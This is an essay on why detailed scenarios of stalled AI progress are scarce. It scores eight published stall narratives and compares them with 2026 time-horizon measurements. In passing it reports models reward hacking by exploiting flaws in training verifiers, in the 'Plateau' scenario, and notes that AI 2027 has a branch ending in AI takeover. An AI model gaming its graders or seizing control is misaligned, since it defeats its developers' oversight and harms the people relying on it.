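# Why detailed scenarios of stalled AI progress are rarely written

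## What a detailed stall scenario would contain

The best-known scenarios of how artificial intelligence might develop describe it radically changing the economy or the balance of power within about a decade. Far fewer describe a stall, or plateau, in which the most capable AI systems stop improving much for a period of years. This imbalance matters to people who have to commit early, such as an energy ministry deciding how many power stations data centres will need, or a student choosing a profession that AI may or may not take over. They can find several detailed scenarios of rapid progress, but much less about how a stall would unfold year by year.

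### What scenarios are for

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually written to test plans. A forecast is a prediction, often with a probability attached. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, explains the difference through forecasting models, most of which project historical trends forward. An analyst can vary the assumptions in such a model, such as the economic growth rate, to get high, medium and low results. But the model still treats the system as working the same way throughout, which becomes wrong over longer periods. Scenario writers let the system change. They usually write several accounts and expect that no single one will come true, though parts of several probably will.

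Officials can then check whether a policy would still work in each scenario. British departments did this with a first set of AI scenarios drawn up in 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces that set with five new narratives and does not estimate how likely each one is. Firms use scenarios in much the same way. Chief strategy officers contributed to the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which is meant to inform corporate strategy and investment. The oil company Shell publishes energy scenarios that combine a quantitative model with a narrative, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, drew on them when it built its own AI scenarios.

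A scenario can be worth writing even if the future it describes is unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that defence planners argue about the odds of a given crisis but don't wait to agree before they prepare. They pick contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and demand preparation. Planners may also weigh a future by its leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if that future comes about. An hour spent laying sandbags does a lot of good if the river floods and none if it stays low, so a householder may sensibly prepare for a flood even when it is the less likely outcome. Some people who plan for AI reason the same way about worlds where AI progress stalls.

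### Stall, slowdown and slow diffusion

People who say that AI is slowing down can mean different things. In a stall, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) barely improve for years. In a slowdown, they keep improving, but clearly more slowly than before. In slow diffusion, existing AI systems spread slowly through firms, governments and daily life, which can happen even while frontier models improve quickly.

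*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), quantifies the difference between a stall and a slowdown. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In the stall, the horizon doubles once from its 2025 level and then stays there. In the slowdown, it keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 30% longer. The two scenarios differ widely by mid-2030, and the table gives the length of task that the leading systems would then finish more than half the time.

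| Kind of task | Stall | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 1 day | over a month |
| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Each case has a historical analogue in the paper. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier. Researchers discovered new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, and more slowly after that.

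The stall column is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the software horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. A stall is still possible, since it concerns the rate of improvement and can begin at any level of capability. But a stalled world imagined now has to contain far more capable AI than one imagined in 2025.

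The definition of a stall is also loose enough to include some progress. Hobbs and colleagues sketch one variant in which systems get better at coding and mathematics but at almost nothing else, and another in which they learn to do simple computer errands reliably. Both count as stalls here because general capability stays roughly flat.

Slow diffusion is easy to mistake for a stall, since most people encounter AI at work rather than through benchmarks. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how far apart forecasts of capability and deployment can be. As Sarma and colleagues report, the median answer for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. Wording alone can move such answers by ten or fifteen years, so the 69-year gap is not a reliable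 measure of the delay, but it is much too wide for wording alone to explain.

A stall can also coexist with very heavy use of AI. In the OECD's stall scenario, companies keep adopting existing systems and building applications on them. Air travel similarly kept growing for decades after airliners stopped getting faster. The Government Office for Science has two slowdown scenarios with the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5. Slow Burn also scores 1 for adoption, while Open Frontier scores 3. Even an adoption score of 1 means that individuals and businesses use AI regularly.

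A stall also doesn't have to be permanent. In the outlook to 2040 that accompanies Slow Burn, developers keep searching for new designs after progress has slowed, and institutions may be unprepared for a late breakthrough. A stall scenario therefore needs to describe how the stall ends, or at least what would end it.

### What could cause a stall

The candidates are fairly well known:

- The gains from scaling could fade: developers have long improved models by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power, and that regularity is an observed trend with no guarantee behind it.
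- Useful data could run short, whether text for the first phase of training or problems with checkable answers for the later phase that teaches models to reason.
- Computing power could become too scarce or too expensive, given that each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.
- Electricity could become the limit, and estimates that Hobbs and colleagues cite have power beginning to constrain the growth of training runs around 2030.
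- Investment could collapse, either in a general recession or because customers will not pay enough for better models to justify the cost of training them.
- Governments could halt development deliberately, by law or treaty, or do so by accident with rules meant for something else.
- A supply shock could cut off chips, most obviously if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, a case that the Centre for Future Generations includes among its possible drivers of AI's future.

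Any one of these might only slow progress, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same inputs. Progress would stall completely only if new ideas also ran out or the shock were very large.

The cause of the stall shapes the rest of the scenario. If models hit a technical ceiling, Hobbs and colleagues note, investment could stay high and the public could remain quite content with AI. A financial collapse would hurt the companies that sell AI services as well as those that train new models. A blockade would leave everyone with the chips they already own and a strong reason to ration them. The cause also affects how the stall ends, since chip factories can reopen but nobody can schedule the discovery of a new architecture.

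### *AI 2027* as a model of detail

The standard example of a detailed AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is about transformation. It follows an American company that reaches superhuman AI by automating its own AI research, an outcome Kokotajlo and colleagues consider quite plausible this decade. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, worked on the story for more than half a year (*Our first project*) and drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which participants played governments and companies (*About Us*). The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next, and several times discarded everything and started over.

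The result is a chain of dated episodes, which cover a few months each at first ("Late 2025", "Early 2026") and one month each from January 2027. The main actors are fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and they have reasons for what they do. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both DeepCent and its American rivals. China's leader distrusts software companies and would rather build factories, until hawks in the party persuade him that the race is too important to ignore. He then nationalises AI research, and DeepCent ends up leading a collective with almost half of China's AI computing power.

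AI 2027 gives specific figures throughout. By late 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres that draws 2 gigawatts. It has trained a model with 10^27 operations, fifty times the figure given for GPT-4. In early 2026, its AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months.

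The characters' choices also have consequences. In February 2027 the American president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides to hold off and adds security requirements to a contract instead. These come too late to stop Chinese agents from stealing the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes it up, and the race intensifies. Later the plot splits into two branches, one ending in an AI takeover and the other in a qualified utopia. The host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the authors, called this structure "slightly choose-your-own-adventure". The front page of *AI 2027* labels the branches "race" and "slowdown", but superhuman AI arrives in both, so the second is not a slowdown in the sense defined above.

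*AI 2027* has five supporting forecasts, on computing power, timelines (when AI will reach named levels), takeoff (how fast it improves after that), the goals AI systems will have, and security. In the takeoff forecast, for example, the authors estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, adjust for how much AI speeds up the research, and repeat the calculation for the milestone after that. They estimate that going from a superhuman coder to general superintelligence would take about one year. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed these forecasts, and that they make the scenario more than a "cool story".

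*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy, which most scenario writers disclaim, but its form is useful whether or not its predictions hold. According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, this is because a plan that sounds fine in the abstract often proves unworkable when its author has to write down what each party would do next. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that neither side would have the technology to check that the other was complying, and had to go back and add a crash programme to develop it.

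Five tests of detail follow from this example, and a stall scenario could meet all of them:

1. A dated sequence. Events happen in order, at stated times, between the present and the end of the story. A portrait of the world in 2030 fails, however rich it is.
2. Named kinds of actor with motives. "Industry" is too vague; a developer that has borrowed against next year's revenue is specific enough, provided that its behaviour follows from the debt.
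3. A stated cause of the stall. The writer commits to one cause or a definite combination. A menu of things that might have gone wrong fails, since each would lead to a different story.
4. Numbers. These include the level at which capability stops, and quantities that a planner could put into a budget, such as spending on data centres or the share of firms that use AI.
5. Decisions with consequences. Somebody chooses one option over another, and the story follows what comes of it.

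A scenario can pass the tests with less than *AI 2027* contains. It needs no second ending or supporting forecasts, because requiring them would exclude nearly anything a single author could write, and the AI Futures Project holds that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. Although the tests come from a story about explosive change, they are fair to a stall scenario too, because plenty happens when progress falters. Slow Burn describes only a slowdown, yet in it a market correction in 2028 squeezes credit, many start-ups collapse, and the surviving developers turn from pure software advances to infrastructure and to selling what they already have. A writer can date these events, attach figures to them and show who decided what.

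Passing the tests would not make a scenario probable. The AI Futures Project concedes that readers can't tell from a story which details its author is sure of, and that people rate events as more likely when they can easily picture them. Both problems would affect a vivid stall scenario as much as a vivid takeover scenario.

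## How many stall scenarios exist, and how detailed they are

Eight published texts come close enough to a detailed stall scenario to score on these five tests. Two are entries in official scenario sets, one is a think-tank narrative, and the other five are posts by individuals, most of them on forums where people discuss AI risk. Some are descriptions of a single year, some are stories, and some are mainly arguments that a plateau is coming, with a few predictions.

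### Portraits of 2030

The most careful description of stalled AI is "Progress Stalls", the first of four trajectories in the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues. In this scenario, frontier systems plateau soon after 2025, and the best systems of mid-2030 are much like those of 2025, only easier to use and better integrated with other software. They know a great deal and can do some university-level mathematics, but they still invent facts. They barely learn after training, and their memory consists of notes and the large amount of text they can process at once. They lose coherence on long tasks, so people have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the output.

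Hobbs and colleagues use two sets of figures to describe this scenario. The first is the time horizons already mentioned, which also include three hours for driving without human help and four minutes for navigating websites. The second comes from the OECD's capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, with 5 roughly at human level. In the stall, all nine scores stay at their late-2024 levels of 2 or 3. Even the two variants that allow some progress each raise only one score, by one point. "AI as a Narrow Tool" raises problem solving, and "Simple AI Agents" raises metacognition, a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning.

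Hobbs and colleagues allow for several causes of a stall, including technical limits, a loss of investment and a change of policy. Their historical analogue, the levelling-off of airliner speeds, fits only the technical causes. Airliners ran into a physical barrier while airlines still had plenty of customers, so the analogue is little help to a planner worried about a stall that starts with a funding collapse.

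The OECD's stall scenario includes almost no people and little about the wider world, apart from the continued spread of existing systems. No developer cancels a data centre and no government changes a law. The OECD left such events out deliberately, because it offers the trajectories as a baseline from which others can analyse impacts. The stall gets the same five pages and layout as each of the other three trajectories, including the one that runs to superintelligence.

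Slow Burn, the nearest British equivalent, is a far more detailed scenario from the Government Office for Science. Progress slows after 2028 because computing power is tight, current designs reach their limits, and good data for specialised work is scarce. A market correction in 2028 slows Britain's growth somewhat but causes no recession, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. Developers increasingly compete on price, which favours China because of its energy supply and manufacturing capacity.

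In Slow Burn, well-resourced firms in finance, technology, professional services and the life sciences account for most AI adoption. Elsewhere, legal liability, unreliable systems and public hostility hold AI back, and populist parties campaign against it. The people who lose their jobs are mainly junior staff and those who do routine tasks, especially in software, customer service and accountancy, and they often take a large pay cut to start another career. Many other office workers spend the day supervising several AI agents.

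But all of this happens in a world with much better AI than today's, where by 2030 AI systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The Government Office for Science states that even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Slow Burn therefore describes a slowdown rather than a stall, and no other narrative in the set assumes less capable AI. A department that tests a policy against all five narratives never tests it against frontier AI that stops improving. The office also leaves out British government action so that departments can try out their own. That makes sense for its purpose, but it removes the decisions a British planner would most want to follow.

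Despite its title, the World Economic Forum's scenario "Stalled Progress" is closer to slow diffusion than to a stall in AI. AI improves steadily, but workers lack the skills to use it. Productivity growth is patchy, and most of the gains go to firms and regions that already have AI expertise. None of the scenarios in the set includes a stall, because the AI axis runs from incremental to exponential progress.

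*AI in 2035* paints a hopeful picture of society, assuming no fundamental leaps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across most mental work. The sketch is too early to score. It doesn't yet explain what would have to happen, when and why, which its author leaves for a possible later version.

### A stall told year by year

"Plateau" is the fullest of the eight stall narratives. It is one of five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). It opens in mid-2025, when new reasoning models do well at coding and mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, but still get simple facts wrong, such as whether bowling balls float. Companies release agents that operate other software on a user's behalf. Specialised agents catch on, and accountants rely on them daily by the end of the year. General-purpose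 agents are slow, expensive and easily sidetracked.

Developers also begin to run out of high-quality text to train on, and money for very large data centres becomes harder to find. A renewed trade war between the United States and China pushes up the cost of building in America, where analysts expect a recession. European governments see a chance to catch up and announce projects worth billions of euros, often backed by private money from the Middle East. The top company in one member state almost matches the American and Chinese leaders.

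The largest models keep growing into 2026 because developers secured the money for their data centres before the downturn. Most AI chips are now used for trial-and-error training, in which software called a verifier grades each attempt. This works very well on narrow tasks. But every field needs its own verifier, and models often learn to exploit flaws in the verifier instead of mastering the task, which is known as reward hacking. Developers use AI to write the verifiers, but these are often even easier to exploit.

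By late 2026 capabilities have levelled off. Developers focus on shrinking good models to run on phones and laptops, and on building office software that locks customers in. Policymakers and defence analysts stop expecting AI to give either superpower a decisive military edge, so talk of an arms race fades.

At the start of 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt to produce reliable agents. It begins a training run with five times the computing power of any public model, hoping that scale and a new training method will be enough. If the run fails, the company will follow its competitors and concentrate on selling what it has.

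In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the new agent is only modestly better, the chief executive makes an offhand remark about a possible "AI winter", and AI shares plunge. Funding rounds collapse, and many start-ups turn to consulting or quietly close. Only the biggest companies, which have large market shares and customers in business and government, can survive the downturn.

Ordinary users hardly suffer. Coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each have tens of millions of users, and free models keep prices low. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations have their own AI defences. Investors cautiously return during 2028, much as they did after the dot-com crash, and by 2029 most people regard AI as just another tool.

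This is a true stall scenario, in which events follow from a specific combination of causes. The shortage of data weakens the models, weak models put off investors, and FrontierAI gambles because it has few other ways to keep its lead. But the scenario covers almost four years in roughly 1,500 words and lacks detail that a planner would want. It gives figures for the training runs but none for the crash, so a reader can't tell how far shares fall, how many people lose their jobs, or what happens to the data centres and their lenders. Özcan and colleagues provide quantitative projections with the full study, but few of those numbers appear in the story.

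"Plateau" also contains few decisions. Which of its two endings follows depends on whether a training run works, which nobody in the story can choose, and in "A Bright Winter", the ending where the run fails, governments do almost nothing. That ending stops in early 2029 without indicating whether frontier progress will resume. The training run succeeds in the other ending, so only one of the two describes a lasting stall.

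"A Bright Winter" is also gentler than the team's own advice suggests. The web edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, warns that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, because even existing AI could change the nature of work if enough people adopted it. Yet in "A Bright Winter" most people have time to adapt, and writers and artists work with AI instead of losing out to it. The Centre did not write a harsher stall that would fit the warning better, in which existing systems are good enough to displace many workers but never get good enough to make everyone rich.

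### Stories by individuals

After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project invited other people to write their own scenarios. One early reply was Yitz's *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025), which keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A trade war turns into what people call a second Great Depression. OpenBrain, the leading American developer, loses a planned purchase of data centres and can barely afford its next training run. Late in 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, wreck their own factory to prevent China from taking it. Both superpowers rush to build replacements, which will take more than four years even on optimistic projections. The American president then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself.

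In the scenario, computing power is now capped for about five years, which is an excellent premise for a stall, but AI is still improving when the cap takes effect. By the end of 2026, the newest models can work for about a day before their performance degrades, and they have made each AI researcher roughly three times as efficient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, commented under the post that very few people had taken up the invitation and that this was the best attempt so far. His main complaint was that it ended before 2028 and 2029, when the shortage would have started to matter.

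Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, sketched a different stall in a few lines. Nesov reasoned that if reliable agents don't arrive, the computing systems used to train single models will reach a cost of about $100 billion each and then grow only as fast as chips improve. Chinese companies would be between ten and a hundred times behind in training compute, partly because AI would never become a national priority. "Plateau" lacks figures of this kind, but nobody built a story around Nesov's.

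*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) is a much more complete response to the same call. It goes season by season from summer 2025 to autumn 2029, then jumps to 2035. In the scenario, AI hits a ceiling on intelligence, defined as the ability to solve difficult, novel problems. Matching a typical person's intelligence turns out to be far easier than matching a clever person's. In spring 2027, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, and most AI research remains hard to automate.

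However, almost everything else keeps improving. AI systems become reliable and learn to work for long periods, and most jobs don't require genius. Hiring for office work has almost stopped by summer 2027. Reported unemployment is 6% in the winter of 2026–27, passes 10% a year later, and reaches 25% by the end of 2029, when the economy is growing by 20% a year. Humanoid robots can do nearly any physical job by December 2028. President Trump sends out several rounds of stimulus cheques. His vice-president, JD Vance, endorses a basic income shortly before the 2028 election, wins, and signs it into law at $1,000 a month for each adult.

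This scenario describes a drastic transformation, but Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues call it "medium" because it stops short of superintelligence. They reserve "low" for futures in which new AI has little effect, and they don't write one. Still, they show that a scenario can have a plot even when AI's abilities are limited. The election, the layoffs and the fight over who gets the profits all follow from an AI that has stopped improving.

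*Slopworld 2035* comes closer to a stall. In this piece of science fiction, AI hardly improves except in areas with plenty of data. It isn't good enough to replace experts, but companies replace them anyway, because investors have paid for machines that can do so and only investors' enthusiasm is keeping the world economy from collapse. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of its architects and sells buildings designed through a chatbot. One apartment block has its basement in the wrong place and no boiler room. Vastum loses money on the work, but investors cover the losses because they expect the AI to improve.

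The same pattern spreads to medicine, education, air traffic control and finally the American nuclear warning system, which mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for missiles and starts a war. The author thinks the story very unlikely and calls it a reflection of present-day worries. It has almost no dates or quantities, and some of it is plainly satire. But it describes better than "Plateau" how people might behave when their income depends on progress that has stopped. After writing the story, the author also has the impression that people who doubt AI's capabilities have little incentive to write about it in depth.

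### Arguments that a plateau is coming

The last two texts are mostly arguments for why AI will level off. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step processing, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. Lunt argues that language models are good at shallow thinking but terrible at deep thinking because of their design. GPT-3 passes information through only 96 enormously wide layers, so it can memorise a great deal without having to form a compact understanding of the world. It also can't return to an earlier layer to reconsider. Lunt admits that the argument rests on intuition from programming work.

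Most of the predictions are about what won't happen by the end of 2027: AI won't have automated AI research or taken many jobs outside a few fields, Chinese spies won't have stolen any model weights, and no president will be seriously discussing nationalisation. A few are about things that will happen, such as the market for AI companions at least doubling. A list like this is useful for checking a forecaster later, but much less useful for planning, because it contains no sequence of events and no decisions for anyone to make.

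*A Bear Case* opens with a disclaimer that it "isn't really a 'timeline'", since the author doesn't know the timings. It argues that training on problems with checkable answers will produce reliable tools for particular tasks and little else. Parts of its short section on the real world could be expanded into a scenario. AI companies keep enthusiasm high for years because they need the investment. Some employers lay off many staff because they believe exaggerated claims, and competitors who didn't make that mistake drive them out of business. By the 2030s, language models are useful tools throughout the economy. Then somebody finds a different approach to AI and, by default, everyone dies within a year. The author devotes a few paragraphs to what happens during the stall before this catastrophe.

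### How the texts score

The table applies the five tests to all eight texts. The second column shows whether frontier AI stalls in each text, because a text can be detailed about something else.

| Text | Does frontier AI stall? | Dated sequence | Actors with motives | Stated cause | Numbers | Decisions with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
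| Slow Burn, Government Office for Science | No, it slows | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Plateau with A Bright Winter, Özcan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline, Yitz | Not by late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A Medium Scenario, Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues | No, it transforms the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Slopworld 2035* | Roughly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
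| My AI Predictions for 2027, Lunt | Roughly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *A Bear Case* | Roughly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Some of these judgements are close. A generous reader could say that "Plateau" meets the criterion for decisions, since FrontierAI chooses to gamble and the crash follows. It is harder to argue that it meets the one for numbers, because the story leaves out how capable AI is when progress stops and how much anybody spends or loses afterwards.

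The only text that passes all five tests isn't about a stall. Of those in which AI does level off, only "A Bright Winter" has a dated sequence, and none has figures an energy ministry could use in a plan. "Progress Stalls" has the best measurements of capability but no events. *Slopworld 2035* has plenty of events and consequences but no timeline. A writer could fairly easily combine the strengths of these three, which suggests that the form isn't the obstacle.

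Stated causes of a stall are much more common than claims that stall scenarios are scarce might suggest. Six texts commit to a reason why AI stalls or slows, and a seventh, by Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, commits to a reason why its intelligence stops rising. Writers explain at length why progress would stop but say little about the following years, when companies would have to repay their debts and governments would have to revise their plans.

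Futures with more powerful AI have attracted far more effort. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, held a contest for visions of a good future with AGI. It drew about 150 entries, and the institute chose 20 finalists, as Wagner reports in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. Every entry had to include AGI, which ruled out a stall. The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit, later commissioned two detailed futures for 2035, introduced in *Two new AI futures mapped out*. One relies on AI as a tool and the other on "d/acc", a strategy of speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies. Both include timelines and enabling conditions, and the institute labels neither a stall.

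Long, detailed stall scenarios are scarce, although scenario sets include short stall entries and essays predicting a plateau are easy to find. Hardly any long account holds frontier AI roughly level for several years, dates the events, puts figures on spending and jobs, and traces the results of choices by firms and governments. "A Bright Winter" does this on a small scale. It was published in July 2025, and the other two dated stories are a little older, so all three start from much weaker AI than exists now. The three institutional sets published in 2026 contain no replacement.

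The list behind this count is certainly incomplete. It comes mainly from four web searches in English, none of them aimed at fiction or think tanks. News archives, preprint servers and work in other languages were not searched. Chinese research institutes and European ministries may well have written stall scenarios, and banks and consultancies may hold private ones. The searches were also skewed towards forums where many people expect rapid progress, and sceptics may publish elsewhere. Any of these places could hold a long, detailed stall scenario, so it is safer to say that hardly any exist than that none do.

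## Whether a stall is too unlikely to be worth writing about

The simplest explanation for the shortage is that people who write AI scenarios don't expect progress to stop. Few authors will spend months on a future they don't believe in, and the events of 2026 have made a stall harder to believe in. This accounts for some of the shortage, but planners routinely prepare for things they consider unlikely, and fast progress this year is weak evidence about whether AI will stall in 2030.

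### How likely people think a stall is

Neither of the official scenario sets that include a stall or slowdown estimates how likely it is. Hobbs and colleagues say AI's path is too uncertain to assign probabilities. They conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of their four trajectories, including the stall, and the experts they consulted agreed. Those experts also had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030. A forecasting panel may have estimated the chance of a stall directly, and that estimate would be more useful than these general statements.

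In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits predictions made that January, when the best measured model could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, expected that task length to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would stay below about 15 hours, triple the January level. A year without progress would therefore have been a great surprise. By early March, Cotra already considered the forecast much too low.

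However, planners usually care about more than one year. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier progress has a 5% chance of stalling in any given year. The chance that a stall begins within the next ten years is then about 40%, assuming nothing more dramatic happens first. Someone could therefore confidently expect rapid progress in 2027 and still think a stall fairly likely by 2036.

Forecasts of when AI will reach some high level can't fill this gap. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but a researcher who gives that date may expect AI to improve every year until then. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that if time horizons keep doubling at the rate observed in 2025, AI that matches or surpasses people across most abilities could arrive by 2037. So a person can expect to wait more than a decade for such AI without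 expecting even a slowdown.

### How quickly the OECD's stall went out of date

The OECD's stall scenario is the easiest to check because it has the best numbers. Hobbs and colleagues set the 2030 ceiling for software tasks by doubling GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes. That gives about four and a half hours, which they list as 4 hours. At the trend they observed, a doubling every seven months, AI would reach that ceiling in roughly half a year. AI had already passed it when the OECD published the paper in February 2026.

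METR added Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the five-hour horizon, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 19 December 2025. It added Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, on 20 February 2026.

| Measurement or scenario | Length of software task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| Best model, March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
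| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| OECD stall, mid-2030 | 4 hours |
| OECD slowdown, mid-2030 | 2 days |

Progress is also well ahead of the OECD's slowdown scenario. If each doubling of the horizon takes 30% longer than the one before, the horizon doesn't reach 12 hours until some time in 2027.

These figures are less exact than they look. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The system's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

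METR had few very long tasks to test with, so the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is above the OECD's ceiling for 2030.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This does little to support the OECD's ceiling, because such an error would also change the GPT-5 figure the ceiling is based on.

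Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in 2024 was easier than the chart suggests, but the gains since GPT-5 are in the range where longer tasks are harder.

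The best models soon became too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published further measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, the new test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

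A stall in frontier progress might take a while to recognize from the chart, because a flat line could also mean that the test had no harder tasks left.

### "Plateau" and the events of 2026

The Centre for Future Generations dated the events in "Plateau", so readers can compare the story with the year it describes. By late 2026 in the story, developers have used up the good training data, investment has dried up, and capabilities have levelled off.

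The Government Office for Science cites figures showing that outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025, whereas in "Plateau" money for large data centres starts to become scarce that year. In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster offering.

Data is a less clear case. The Government Office for Science reports that developers may run out of public text written by people before 2030. It is unsure whether this will hold them back, since they can also train on images, video, artificial data and practice problems that a computer can grade. In the story, attempts to produce artificial data are costly and don't work well. A real shortage may still come, but it hasn't yet caused the plateau the story describes.

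The claim about capabilities has held up worst. METR's evaluators had access to internal company data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

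Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The assessment also covers only one company. But even the bottom of the range is an acceleration, while "Plateau" has progress flattening out during the same period. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A writer who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to work on something other than a stall.

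"Plateau" was right about some things, including that coding agents would become routine in software teams. The story also has AI improving quickly on tasks that software can grade and much less on others, and METR's November tests found a gap of this kind. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI's judgement is behind its coding, but not that its judgement has stopped improving. Still, if progress does stall for technical reasons, the mechanism in "Plateau" remains a reasonable guess at the cause.

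Both scenarios went out of date largely because their stalls began almost immediately. Developers release new models every few months, and the next much better one refutes a stall that was supposed to have started already. A transformation scenario, by contrast, can survive a delay because the transformation may still be coming.

Writers can address this by starting the stall several years ahead, as Slow Burn does with its slowdown after 2028, but they then have to work out how capable AI will be when progress stops and how it will have affected the economy by then. The first half of a stall scenario written today might look a lot like the first half of a transformation scenario. This extra work may put off some writers who think a stall quite possible.

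### From "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn"

The British Government Office for Science dealt with the same problem when rewriting its AI scenarios. In the first set, from 2023, the scenario closest to Slow Burn was called "AI Disappoints". The office says Slow Burn instead treats AI as "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", though its most advanced abilities may arrive late. The new scenario also gives more attention to how companies could build better products from existing models without radically improving the models themselves.

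The office also lowered the scenario's adoption score from 2 to 1, because the scenario now represents the lowest level of adoption the office considers plausible by 2030. Even the lowest scores stand for widespread use and better systems than today's, so the worst case for AI progress has in effect risen along with the technology.

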